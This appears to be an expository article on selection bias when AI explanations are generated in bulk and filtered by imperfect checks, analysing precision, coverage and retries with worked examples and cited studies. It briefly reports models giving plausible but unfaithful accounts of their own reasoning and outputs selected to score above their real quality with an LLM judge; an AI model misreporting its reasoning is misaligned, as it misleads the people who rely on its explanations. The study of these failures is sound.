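# Selection bias when AI explanations are generated in bulk and filtered by a check

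## How explanations are generated, checked and selected

An explanation of an AI model is a statement about why the model gave a certain output or what one of its internal parts does. Researchers used to write these explanations by hand, but language models now write them in bulk. Many are wrong, so a common remedy is to generate several, test each and keep one that does well. This introduces selection bias, the error that arises when the cases a person sees are not representative of all the cases. Here, the reader sees only explanations that passed a test, which are not representative of what the language model usually writes.

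### One decision and five explanations

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to flag heart disease. (*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of this case.) Given the record of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, the model answers "high risk". When a clinician asks why, the software has the same model generate five explanations. According to the first, the answer would have been "low risk" at a blood pressure of 110. According to the second, it would have been "low risk" at age 55. The third cites cholesterol, the fourth cites the patient's sex, and the fifth cites blood pressure again, but with a drop to only 130. The software edits the record as each explanation proposes, submits each edited record in a new conversation, and notes whether the answer changes. Suppose only the drop to 110 changes it.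 The clinician then reads one confident sentence about blood pressure and doesn't see the four explanations that failed, which may not even be logged.

The *subject model* is the model whose decision needs explaining. The *explainer* writes the candidate explanations, and may be a separate model or, as here, the subject model itself. The *check* is the test that passes or rejects each candidate; some authors call it a filter or a verifier. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the subject model reached its output or how it would behave.

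Suppose the hospital does this for 100 patients, with invented results. The explainer writes 500 candidates and 200 of them pass, a *pass rate* of 40%. At least one candidate passes for 85 patients, so *coverage* is 85%. If an oracle revealed that 160 of the 200 passing explanations were faithful, *precision among passes* would be 80%, and the other 40 would be *false passes*. A false pass can happen by luck, because a subject model that is close to undecided may change its answer between runs even if the edit has no effect. A real hospital can calculate pass rate and coverage from its log, but it has no oracle, so estimating precision requires a better test than the check itself, usually one that takes more resources.

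Many checks return a score instead of a verdict. A pipeline can then generate *k* candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which is *best-of-k* selection. The *selection error* of a check is the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations of different true quality, with ties counting one half. A coin toss has a selection error of 50%. For example, a pass/fail check might pass 90% of faithful explanations and 30% of unfaithful ones, independently. Given one of each, it passes only the unfaithful one in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of pairs. The two tie in 0.27 + 0.07 = 34% of pairs, because both pass or both fail. Counting half of the ties, the selection error is 3% + 17% = 20%.

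A *fresh test* evaluates the selected explanation on data or trials that were not used to select it. *Selective inference* is the family of statistical methods that stay valid when the same data are used both to choose what to report and to test it.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to readers, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the model's reasoning. They warn that an explanation can have either property without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it. They also rule out using human judgment to measure faithfulness, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful: "if they understood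 the model, interpretation would be unnecessary."

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model drove on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. The stated principle is respectable, and someone reading only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it, but it does not describe what the model does.

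The same study turns faithfulness into a number. A second model tries to predict the subject model's answer on a similar input, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of the 20 possible points, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, so these models' explanations of themselves carry information. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models.

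An explanation can pass under one definition of faithfulness and fail under another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare measures for explanations that pick out the important words of an input. Sufficiency measures whether the model's score holds up when only those words are kept, and comprehensiveness measures whether it falls when they are deleted. Suppose a film review contains "terrible" and "boring", and either word is enough for the model to call the review negative. An explanation that names only "terrible" does perfectly on sufficiency and fails on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The choice of measure matters in consumer credit, where US law requires lenders who reject an applicant to state the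 principal reasons, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Calculating a figure such as precision among passes therefore requires deciding how to measure faithfulness and how much of it is enough.

### Four kinds of explanation and their checks

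The most familiar kind of explanation is free text, a sentence or two of reasons. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, distinguish descriptive explanations, which are meant to be faithful to the model, from persuasive ones, which are meant to help a human reader trust and understand it. They note that researchers often interpret free text as persuasive. The usual check fits that interpretation, since a person, or a model trained to imitate one, decides whether the explanation is acceptable.

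Some free-text reasons allow a harder test. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked language models to pick one of several options, then to name an option they had ruled out and say what its profile lacked. In one item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said it had ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence stating a death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change the choice, so the stated reason had some influence in this item.

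Over many items, the results are much less clear. About a third of the specific complaints were false, since the profile did contain the "missing" fact. In one run with three models, supplying the fact shifted the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57, but three other models showed no significant effect. In the strongest result, the same irrelevant sentence shifted the choice more when it was added to the profile the model had complained about than when it was added to one the model had never mentioned. A check that only recorded whether the answer changed would therefore have passed some reasons because of where the edit was made.

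A counterfactual explanation names a changed input that would have produced a different output, as in the blood pressure case. The check runs the changed input to see whether the decision flips. Mayne and colleagues, whose study supplied the heart-disease example, require a new context window so that the original answer cannot influence the second one. They also ask for the smallest edit that works, because setting every value in the record to its healthiest level would flip almost any diagnosis, but the clinician would learn almost nothing from it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) covers ten open-weight models and scores their counterfactuals on whether the decision flips, how close they are to the original input, and how much they overlap with the words human annotators marked as relevant. The overlap score measures plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's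 standard.

A neuron is a unit inside the subject model that responds more or less strongly to each piece of text. To describe a neuron, the explainer sees passages that it responds to most strongly and writes a phrase saying what they have in common. To check the description, a second model (the simulator) uses only the phrase to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to a set of passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the simulator predicts responses on a scale from 0 to 10 and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual responses, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The method dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000 reached 0.8.

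Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, raised the scores by best-of-*k* selection, and published the losing candidates for one neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Capitalized letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
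| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The five scores average 0.25, but a database that keeps only the top-scoring description of each neuron shows the one that scored 0.86. By this measure, that description is by far the best of the five, but its score is a poor guide to how well the explainer does on a typical attempt.

The fourth kind of explanation is a program, and its check is whether the program reproduces examples. *Hypothesis Search* (2023) used this approach on puzzles before researchers in this line of work applied it to attention heads. GPT-4 proposed many rules linking example inputs to outputs, a model turned the rules into code, and the code was run on the examples. Code that fitted the given examples almost always worked on new ones too. However, this result comes from tasks that have an underlying rule,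 and a part of a neural network may not have a short one.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried it on attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the words around it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Python programs to imitate each head's pattern of weights, and the score was the overlap between the real weights *A* and the program's weights *Â*:

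$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

If a head puts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two words and the program puts 0.5 on each, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, about 0.67. Fewer than 4,000 candidates yielded one program for each of 1,664 heads. Every program written for a model could compete for every head in it, so each head had more candidates than that ratio suggests. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the explainer had written the winning program for a different head. Hayes and colleagues then ran a more demanding check by replacing heads in the models with the winning programs. Replacing up to 30–40% of heads did not significantly hurt performance on question-answering tasks.

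All of these checks must be able to refute an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this one of two conditions for a check's independence. The other is that the explainer's training never had a chance to adapt to the check. An explainer that learns from its own passing explanations violates the second condition. The paper also mentions an older finding that some explanation methods give the same output after the model's weights are randomised, and so explain nothing about the model. Human acceptability does poorly by this standard, because the reader never consults the subject model and would give the same verdict on the same sentence if the weights were random.

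### An early filter: GPT-3 and human acceptability

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) provides a well-documented early example of the acceptability check. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each instance of two tasks: CommonsenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and SNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One explanation came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, and the other four from random sampling.

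Three crowdworkers answered yes or no to each explanation. A smaller language model, used as a filter, learned to predict whether people would accept an explanation. It was given about 5,000 labelled explanations per task, most for training and the rest for tuning. For each of 250 test instances per task, the filter chose one of five candidate explanations. An explanation counted as acceptable only if all three crowdworkers said yes.

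| Explanation shown | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five at random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3's greedy output | 46.3% | 31.5% |
| The filter's choice | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| At least one of the five acceptable | 79.5% | 51.2% |

The filter roughly doubled acceptability on CommonsenseQA compared with a random candidate, and more than doubled it on SNLI. Greedy output is the fairer comparison, since a user without the pipeline would probably have read that instead. The gain over greedy output was smaller, at about 14 points on CommonsenseQA and 7 on SNLI. In head-to-head comparisons on CommonsenseQA, readers preferred GPT-3's explanations to one set of human-written ones 45.7% of the time with greedy output and 70.1% of the time with the filter.

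These results do not measure faithfulness, and the design could not test it, because Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answer from the dataset and asked it to explain that answer. They did this so that raters would not mark an explanation down for defending a wrong answer. When GPT-3 had to answer the questions itself, it got 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SNLI. Around half of the explanations therefore justified an answer that GPT-3 would not have given, and raters scored those explanations about as highly as the rest on most qualities, including acceptability. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not faithful enough for real-world use. A variant of the filter that was given the explanation without the question still picked an acceptable candidate 47.3% of the time on CommonsenseQA, well above chance, so a good part of what people accept depends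 on the wording alone.

### Three questions about a selected explanation

The clinician with one sentence about blood pressure may just want to know whether it is true. That question is about one explanation of one decision, so a fresh test of that explanation gives direct evidence.

Or the clinician may be deciding whether to trust the explainer tomorrow, perhaps on a ward where nobody runs the check. That decision depends on how reliable the explainer's ordinary output is, and the four rejected candidates are as informative about that as the one that passed.

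A hospital deciding whether to buy the system will probably want to know what the subject model typically does, such as whether it relies on blood pressure for most patients or only for this one. A true explanation of one decision does not answer that question, and a thousand true explanations may not either if the check passes the reasons that are easy to confirm and filters out the rest.

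## What a pass/fail check does to the explanations a reader sees

A pass/fail check decides which explanations reach the reader but doesn't change their wording, so it affects only how often each explanation appears. An exact formula for this effect lets us work out what a pass means for each of the clinician's three questions.

### The filtered distribution

For one patient's record, let $p(e)$ be the probability that the explainer writes explanation $e$, and let $a(e)$ be the probability that $e$ passes the check. If the check always returns the same verdict on the same explanation, $a(e)$ is 0 or 1. If it reruns a subject model whose answers vary, $a(e)$ can lie in between. The pass rate $A$ is the average of $a(e)$ over everything the explainer might write, and Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the explanations that pass:

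$$p(e\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{p(e)\,a(e)}{A}, \qquad A=\sum_e p(e)\,a(e)$$

Suppose the explainer cites blood pressure in 40% of its explanations for this patient, age in 40% and sex in 20%. The check always passes the explanations about blood pressure and sex and always rejects those about age, so the pass rate is 60%. The reader sees blood pressure two thirds of the time and sex one third, in the same two-to-one ratio as before, and never learns that the explainer cites age as often as blood pressure. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) study the distribution of outputs that pass such a filter, for a model that writes machine-checked proofs. They note that passing outputs keep their relative probabilities, and that no other way to guarantee a pass stays closer to the original distribution.

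"Closer" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take each explanation the reader might see, find the logarithm of the factor by which filtering raised its probability, and average over what the reader sees. A deterministic check multiplies the probability of every passing explanation by the same factor, $1/A$, so the divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \log\frac{1}{A}$$

With base-2 logarithms, a pass rate of 60% gives 0.7 bits and one of 0.1% gives about 10 bits. For a noisy check, the formula has a second term, the average of $\log a(e)$ over passing explanations. That term is never positive, so a noisy check changes the distribution less than a deterministic one with the same pass rate.

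Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, derive this result and also show that drawing candidates until one passes gives a sample from exactly the filtered distribution. For $e$ to be the first candidate to pass, some number $t$ of earlier candidates must fail, then the explainer must write $e$ and $e$ must pass. This has probability $(1-A)^t p(e)a(e)$, and summing over every possible $t$ gives $p(e)a(e)/A$ again. For a single case, retrying therefore makes an empty screen less likely but doesn't change which explanations the reader tends to see.

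The divergence measures the size of the change but not its direction. A check that passed only true explanations could have the same pass rate, and so the same divergence, as one that passed only false ones. Many checks select for something other than truth. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2027), a language model writes several lines of reasoning about what a customer will want next. The pipeline keeps the one that most raises the predicted likelihood of the product the customer actually chose, and drops the customer from this stage of training if none raises it. This is a sensible way to find useful reasoning, but it does not test whether the reasoning describes how any model reached a recommendation. Such a check could reject most candidates without changing the share that are faithful.

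### Precision and coverage

What matters for truth is how differently the check treats faithful and unfaithful candidates. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are faithful, $\beta$ the chance that a faithful one passes and $\alpha$ the chance that an unfaithful one does. Then

$$\text{precision among passes} = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose an explainer's candidates are faithful 10% of the time, and a check passes 90% of faithful candidates and 20% of unfaithful ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are faithful and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are unfaithful and 180 of those pass. The pass rate is 27%, and only 90 of the 270 passing explanations, one third, are faithful. The check classifies at least 80% of each kind correctly, but unfaithful candidates outnumber faithful ones nine to one, so most of the explanations that pass are still unfaithful.

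In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) expresses the same calculation as odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $\beta/\alpha$, which is 4.5 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2. If $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, a pass carries no information about correctness.

Coverage after $N$ independent draws is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-A)^N$$

With a pass rate of 27%, ten draws give a coverage of about 96%. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of getting a correct answer is coverage multiplied by precision. In the example, that chance is 9% with one draw and 32% with ten. It can never exceed one third, a limit Iyengar calls the precision ceiling.

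The check raises the probability that the explanation a clinician sees is true from 10% to 33%, but the explanation is still twice as likely to be false as true. Drawing ten explanations per patient doesn't improve that probability. Across 100 such patients, about 96 get an explanation, of which 32 are faithful and 64 are not.

The same screen is a poor guide to how reliable the explainer is on a ward where nobody runs the check. Even if an oracle marked every passing explanation true or false, the clinician would see a third of them marked true, over three times the explainer's real rate of 10%. Without the oracle, the clinician sees only that the software has an answer for nearly everyone. Someone who knows the pass rate and both of the check's error rates can calculate the real rate using the statistical methods below, but it can't be calculated from the passing explanations alone.

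Readers can get the third question, what the subject model typically does, wrong even when every explanation is true. Suppose the subject model relies on blood pressure alone for half of its patients and on a combination of weak signals for the other half, and the explainer always describes this correctly. The check edits the record and tests whether the answer changes, so it passes 80% of the explanations that name blood pressure and only 20% of those that name a combination. If the explainer generates one explanation per patient, four fifths of the explanations that readers see name blood pressure alone.

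*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports figures close to those in the worked example. The team ran an AI agent on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent's verifier, which judges proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 responses as potentially correct, a pass rate of 30%. Human mathematicians then graded these responses and set aside 12 as ambiguous. Of the other 200, they found fundamental flaws in 137 and judged 63 technically correct, a precision of 31.5%. Only 13 of the 200, or 6.5%, correctly addressed the problem as intended.

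A second check with the same error rates would raise precision in the worked example from 33% to 69% if its errors were independent of the first one's, because it would multiply the odds by 4.5 again. Such independence is hard to achieve. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same vote helped, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Iyengar proves that extra votes raise the precision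 ceiling on a problem exactly when they raise $\beta/\alpha$.

This can happen even when no one is trying to fool the check. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) instructed a language model to write programs that would impress a language-model judge, and the model failed to inflate the judge's scores. But when they searched the programs it had written honestly, they could select ones that the judge rated far above their real performance.

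### Retrying changes the mix of cases

Retrying does not change precision for a single case, or for many cases of equal difficulty. Real cases vary in difficulty, so retrying lowers precision across the whole set.

Keep the same check and suppose that half of the patients are easy to explain, with 50% of candidates faithful, and half are hard, with 1% faithful. An easy case has a pass rate of 55% and a precision of 82%. A hard case has a pass rate of 21% and a precision of 4%. If the software draws once per patient, easy cases supply most of the passes, and overall precision is 61%. If it keeps drawing until something passes, every patient gets exactly one explanation, so hard cases supply half of them, and precision is the plain average of 82% and 4%, or 43%. For 100 easy and 100 hard cases, the expected results are:

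| Maximum draws per case | Cases with an explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 46 | 30 | 61% |
| 2 | 117 | 67 | 50 | 57% |
| 5 | 167 | 83 | 84 | 50% |
| 10 | 190 | 86 | 104 | 45% |
| No limit | 200 | 86 | 114 | 43% |

Going from five draws to ten adds two or three faithful explanations and about 20 unfaithful ones. A product team that tracks coverage would see it rise from 83% to 95% and might well count that as an improvement.

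Retrying has an advantage on the third question. In the earlier example, every explanation was true, but those naming blood pressure passed more easily. Unlimited retries would give every patient one explanation and restore the true half-and-half split. A pipeline that retries therefore represents the cases better, although its explanation of each case is less reliable.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the loss of precision in computer code. They had language models write up to 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and took the first that passed the exercise's unit tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to find which of the passing programs were wrong. The false positive rate rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the last. This happened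 because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later passes came mostly from hard tasks.

Their appendix models this as belief updating, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the tasks, and Llama gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time. One rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so a program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and one that passes on the third is correct 42% of the time. The number of failed attempts before an explanation passes can also be evidence about whether it is true, but the clinician in the hospital example does not see that number.

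Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each false pass. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best policy for all four models they compared was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing were free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all. False passes rose steeply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and gradually for others, such as the Code Llama family, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

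Later work supports the mechanism. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives from Bayes' theorem that a pass is more likely to be false where the model is weaker, and describes large-scale sampling as a "probability amplifier" for solutions to hard problems that a smaller budget would have filtered out. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) found that false passes can help when all problems share one budget and the software retries each until something passes. A false pass ends the work on a hard problem early, which frees attempts for problems the model can solve. At intermediate budgets, this raised the number of problems solved.

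Differences in difficulty also make the coverage formula inaccurate if it uses an average pass rate. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average pass rate on problems from the MATH benchmark also happens to be 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would have a 96% chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten tries. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

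A team that switches to a better explainer has to measure again how many wrong explanations the check passes. In Iyengar's study of 17 models on HumanEval, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Stroebl and colleagues instead measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, and found it was higher for weaker models. Both results can hold because weaker models write more wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 80%, and every correct program passes. Then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 7% of the strong model's, even though each wrong program by the strong model is about twenty times as likely to pass. If explainers behave like programmers in this respect, a better explainer will make fewer mistakes, but the check will catch a smaller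 share of them.

### When the check is sound

Selection does not undermine a proof that passes a sound check, which is one that nothing false can pass. The proof is valid whether it was the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. In the formula, when $\alpha$ is zero, precision is 100% for any $\pi$ above zero. Aksu likewise notes that a perfect verifier certifies an answer outright, and Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument for the same reason.

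The objection is right that, if the check is sound, the reader can ignore the failures when deciding whether this proof is valid. But the check has to be completely sound, or very nearly so. Suppose a check passes 90% of true candidates and 0.1% of false ones, on a problem so hard that only one candidate in 10,000 is true. About 92% of the passes are then false. A check that works very well on ordinary problems can therefore pass mostly false candidates on the hard problems where people most want to retry.

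Soundness also applies only to the statement that was checked. Of the 63 technically correct solutions in the Erdős project, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and many of those versions were trivial. The check in that project was informal, but Feng and colleagues say that formal verification would not have helped, because an expert still has to decide whether the formal statement captures the intended one. In one case the agent correctly solved a problem that turned out to contain a mistake in Erdős's own paper. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, warns that some of its statements are probably mistranslated into formal language and likely to be easier to resolve. Selection would then make mistranslated statements more common among the solved problems than in the benchmark as a whole, even though every proof is valid.

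Even if a check passes only correct proofs, those proofs don't show how often the system fails. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a formal proof-search agent tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in one formal repository and resolved nine. A reader who saw only the nine proofs could trust all of them but would not know that the agent failed on 97% of the statements. To address this, Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, counts one attempt per problem towards a model's score, with a fixed budget of $300 and 72 hours. It separately lists problems solved in extra, less systematic attempts.

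A denominator helps only if it counts the same kind of thing as the numerator. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a proof-success rate for the Erdős project, because the 13 include problems for which the agent found an existing solution in the literature, and because nobody had verified that all 700 problems labeled "open" in the database were still unsolved.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on the third question because it starts from a random sample. The researchers argue that famous AI proofs give an incomplete picture of what language models can do, so they drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI's models in up to three passes. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these survived review by another instance of the same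 model, a much weaker check than a proof assistant. A language-model reviewer classed roughly 60% of the surviving counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning objects a specialist would try first. One proposed counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture's authors had probably meant to exclude.

Counterexamples outnumbered proofs by 49 to 33 in the first pass, but proofs outnumbered counterexamples by 11 to 6 in the third, and the third-pass counterexamples typically took more ingenuity. Jenne and colleagues used a stronger model for each pass, so repeated attempts alone may not explain the change. Still, someone who saw only the first-pass results would get a different idea of how these models do mathematics than someone who saw only the third-pass results.

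Some explanations can be checked nearly as rigorously as a proof. If the hospital's subject model always gives the same answer to the same record, rerunning it with a blood pressure of 110 proves that the answer there is "low risk". But the clinician will probably take the explanation to mean something broader, such as that blood pressure is the main reason for this patient's result, which the rerun does not prove. The patient's age might matter more, but if the explainer proposed too small a change in age to alter the answer, the check rejected that explanation and the clinician never saw it.

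## What valid counterfactual explanations hide about the invalid ones

A counterfactual explanation is a prediction about the subject model that a computer can test without human judgment. Researchers can therefore count the explanations that fail as well as those that pass, and ask whether the two groups come from the same kinds of cases.

### Editing in one session, testing in another

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) applies this check to explanations that language models write about themselves. In the paper's example, Llama 2 70B reads a biology graduate's résumé and answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software job. The user asks the model to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would answer yes, and the model changes the degree to computer science. In a second session, with no record of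 the first, the model reads the edited résumé and answers yes, so the explanation passes.

Results across five models and four tasks depended heavily on the combination of model and task. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were reliable for film reviews but not for the other three tasks, and the Falcon models' did poorly throughout. Madsen and colleagues note that a failure is less informative than a pass, because another prompt or sample might have produced an edit that worked, which is a reasonable argument for retrying. But they add that ordinary users may accept whatever explanation they get, so they considered it a significant problem if even one natural wording of the request produced unfaithful explanations.

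Their own scores exclude refusals and every input that the model misclassified. If a model mistakes a positive review for a negative one and is then asked to edit it to be negative, it can pass the check without changing anything. Dropping such inputs avoids this problem, but the scores then apply only to inputs the model classifies correctly.

### Valid edits and minimal edits

An edit is *valid* if it flips the decision. A valid edit is *minimal* if no smaller edit would also flip it. Checking this requires finding the nearest input with the opposite decision, and nobody can search every possible résumé. Mayne and colleagues, in the 2025 study that supplied the heart-disease example, avoided this problem by building three small datasets that contain every possible record. The income dataset combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education, giving 1,920 people, and the decision is whether each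 earns over $50,000. The other two datasets have four features each. They cover 1,600 houses, where the decision is whether each costs over $1.5 million, and 1,936 patients, where it is whether each has heart disease.

Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, classified every record, which gave the researchers a complete map of each model's decisions. For each record, a model then proposed one edit under a plain prompt, which asked only for a change that would flip its answer, and one under a minimal prompt, which asked for the smallest such change and explained how to measure it. The measure, Gower's distance, expresses the change in each of the $p$ features as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions:

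$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

*Excess distance* is how much further an edit goes than it needed to. If $z$ is the original record, $z'$ the edited one and $z^*$ the nearest record with the opposite decision, then

$$\text{ED}=d(z,z')-d(z,z^*)$$

Suppose lowering a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130 is the smallest change that flips the diagnosis, but the model proposes 110. Blood pressure in the dataset ranges from 110 to 180, so the proposed edit has a distance of 30/70 divided by 4, or 0.107. The smallest edit has a distance of 0.036, so the excess distance is 0.071.

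Under the plain prompt, nearly every edit was valid, but most changed much more than they needed to. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. This counterfactual is valid, but it shows only that o3 predicts high prices for very large houses.

Under the minimal prompt, validity collapsed. Averaged over the seven models, it fell from 97.14% to 36.30% on the income data, and to about 20% on house prices and 27% on heart disease. The results for o3 were:

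| Data and prompt | Valid edits | Mean excess distance of valid edits | Smallest possible edit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, plain | 100% | 0.16 | 4% |
| Income, minimal | 50% | 0.02 | 26% |
| House prices, plain | 100% | 0.42 | 0% |
| House prices, minimal | 40% | 0.01 | 24% |
| Heart disease, plain | 100% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Heart disease, minimal | 32% | 0.02 | 18% |

The last column counts all records, but the excess distance covers only valid edits. Dividing the last column by the first gives the share of valid edits that were the smallest possible. For o3 under the minimal prompt, that share was between 53% and 59%, so to a reader who saw only the valid edits, o3 would seem to locate its own decision boundary exactly more than half the time. Across all records, it did so between 18% and 26% of the time.

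The same pattern appeared when Mayne and colleagues changed the distance measure, reworded the prompts or made sampling more random. All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Why cautious edits look precise

Mayne and colleagues found that the models' edits were too cautious and worked mainly when the record was already close to the decision boundary. Caution alone can therefore produce a low excess distance among valid edits.

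Suppose patients' distances from the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and a model always makes an edit of 0.04 in the right direction. The edit gives a valid explanation only for the fifth of patients within 0.04 of the boundary. For them it overshoots by 0.02 on average, which matches o3's score on two of the three datasets, even though the model makes the same size of edit however far away the boundary is. Patients are 0.10 from the boundary on average, but those with a valid explanation are only 0.02 from it.

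An even more extreme case is possible in the house data, where the smallest possible change is 500 square feet of area. A model that always proposed that change, in the right direction, would have an excess distance of zero on every valid edit, because no smaller edit exists. But its edit would be invalid for every house that needed a bigger change.

Scoring only the valid explanations can reverse a ranking of models. On house prices, the valid minimal edits of Llama 3.3 70B had a mean excess distance of 0.010, slightly better than o3's 0.015. But only 10% of Llama's edits were valid, compared with 40% of o3's. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores invalid edits, so it doesn't measure how far short of the boundary those edits fell.

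The models did not seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found the model reasoning about what makes houses expensive, as if someone else were setting the price, and never considering what it would answer itself. In one trace, it had to bring a 10,000-square-foot house below $1.5 million and reasoned that 9,500 square feet might be enough. Instructions to predict its own answer to each candidate edit raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since o3 always identified which of four houses was closest to a given one, and the two DeepSeek reasoning models did so at least 98% of the time. Mayne and colleagues suggest that new training objectives may be necessary, and later experiments tested this idea by training on counterfactual checks.

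Validity is sometimes high. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* asked models for minimal edits to film reviews and sentence pairs. Under the basic prompt, the largest model in each of two families flipped its own answer with 82% to 94% of its edits. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. However, the study measured how much of the original text survived, rather than how far the edit was from the smallest one that would work, because nobody can list every possible film review.

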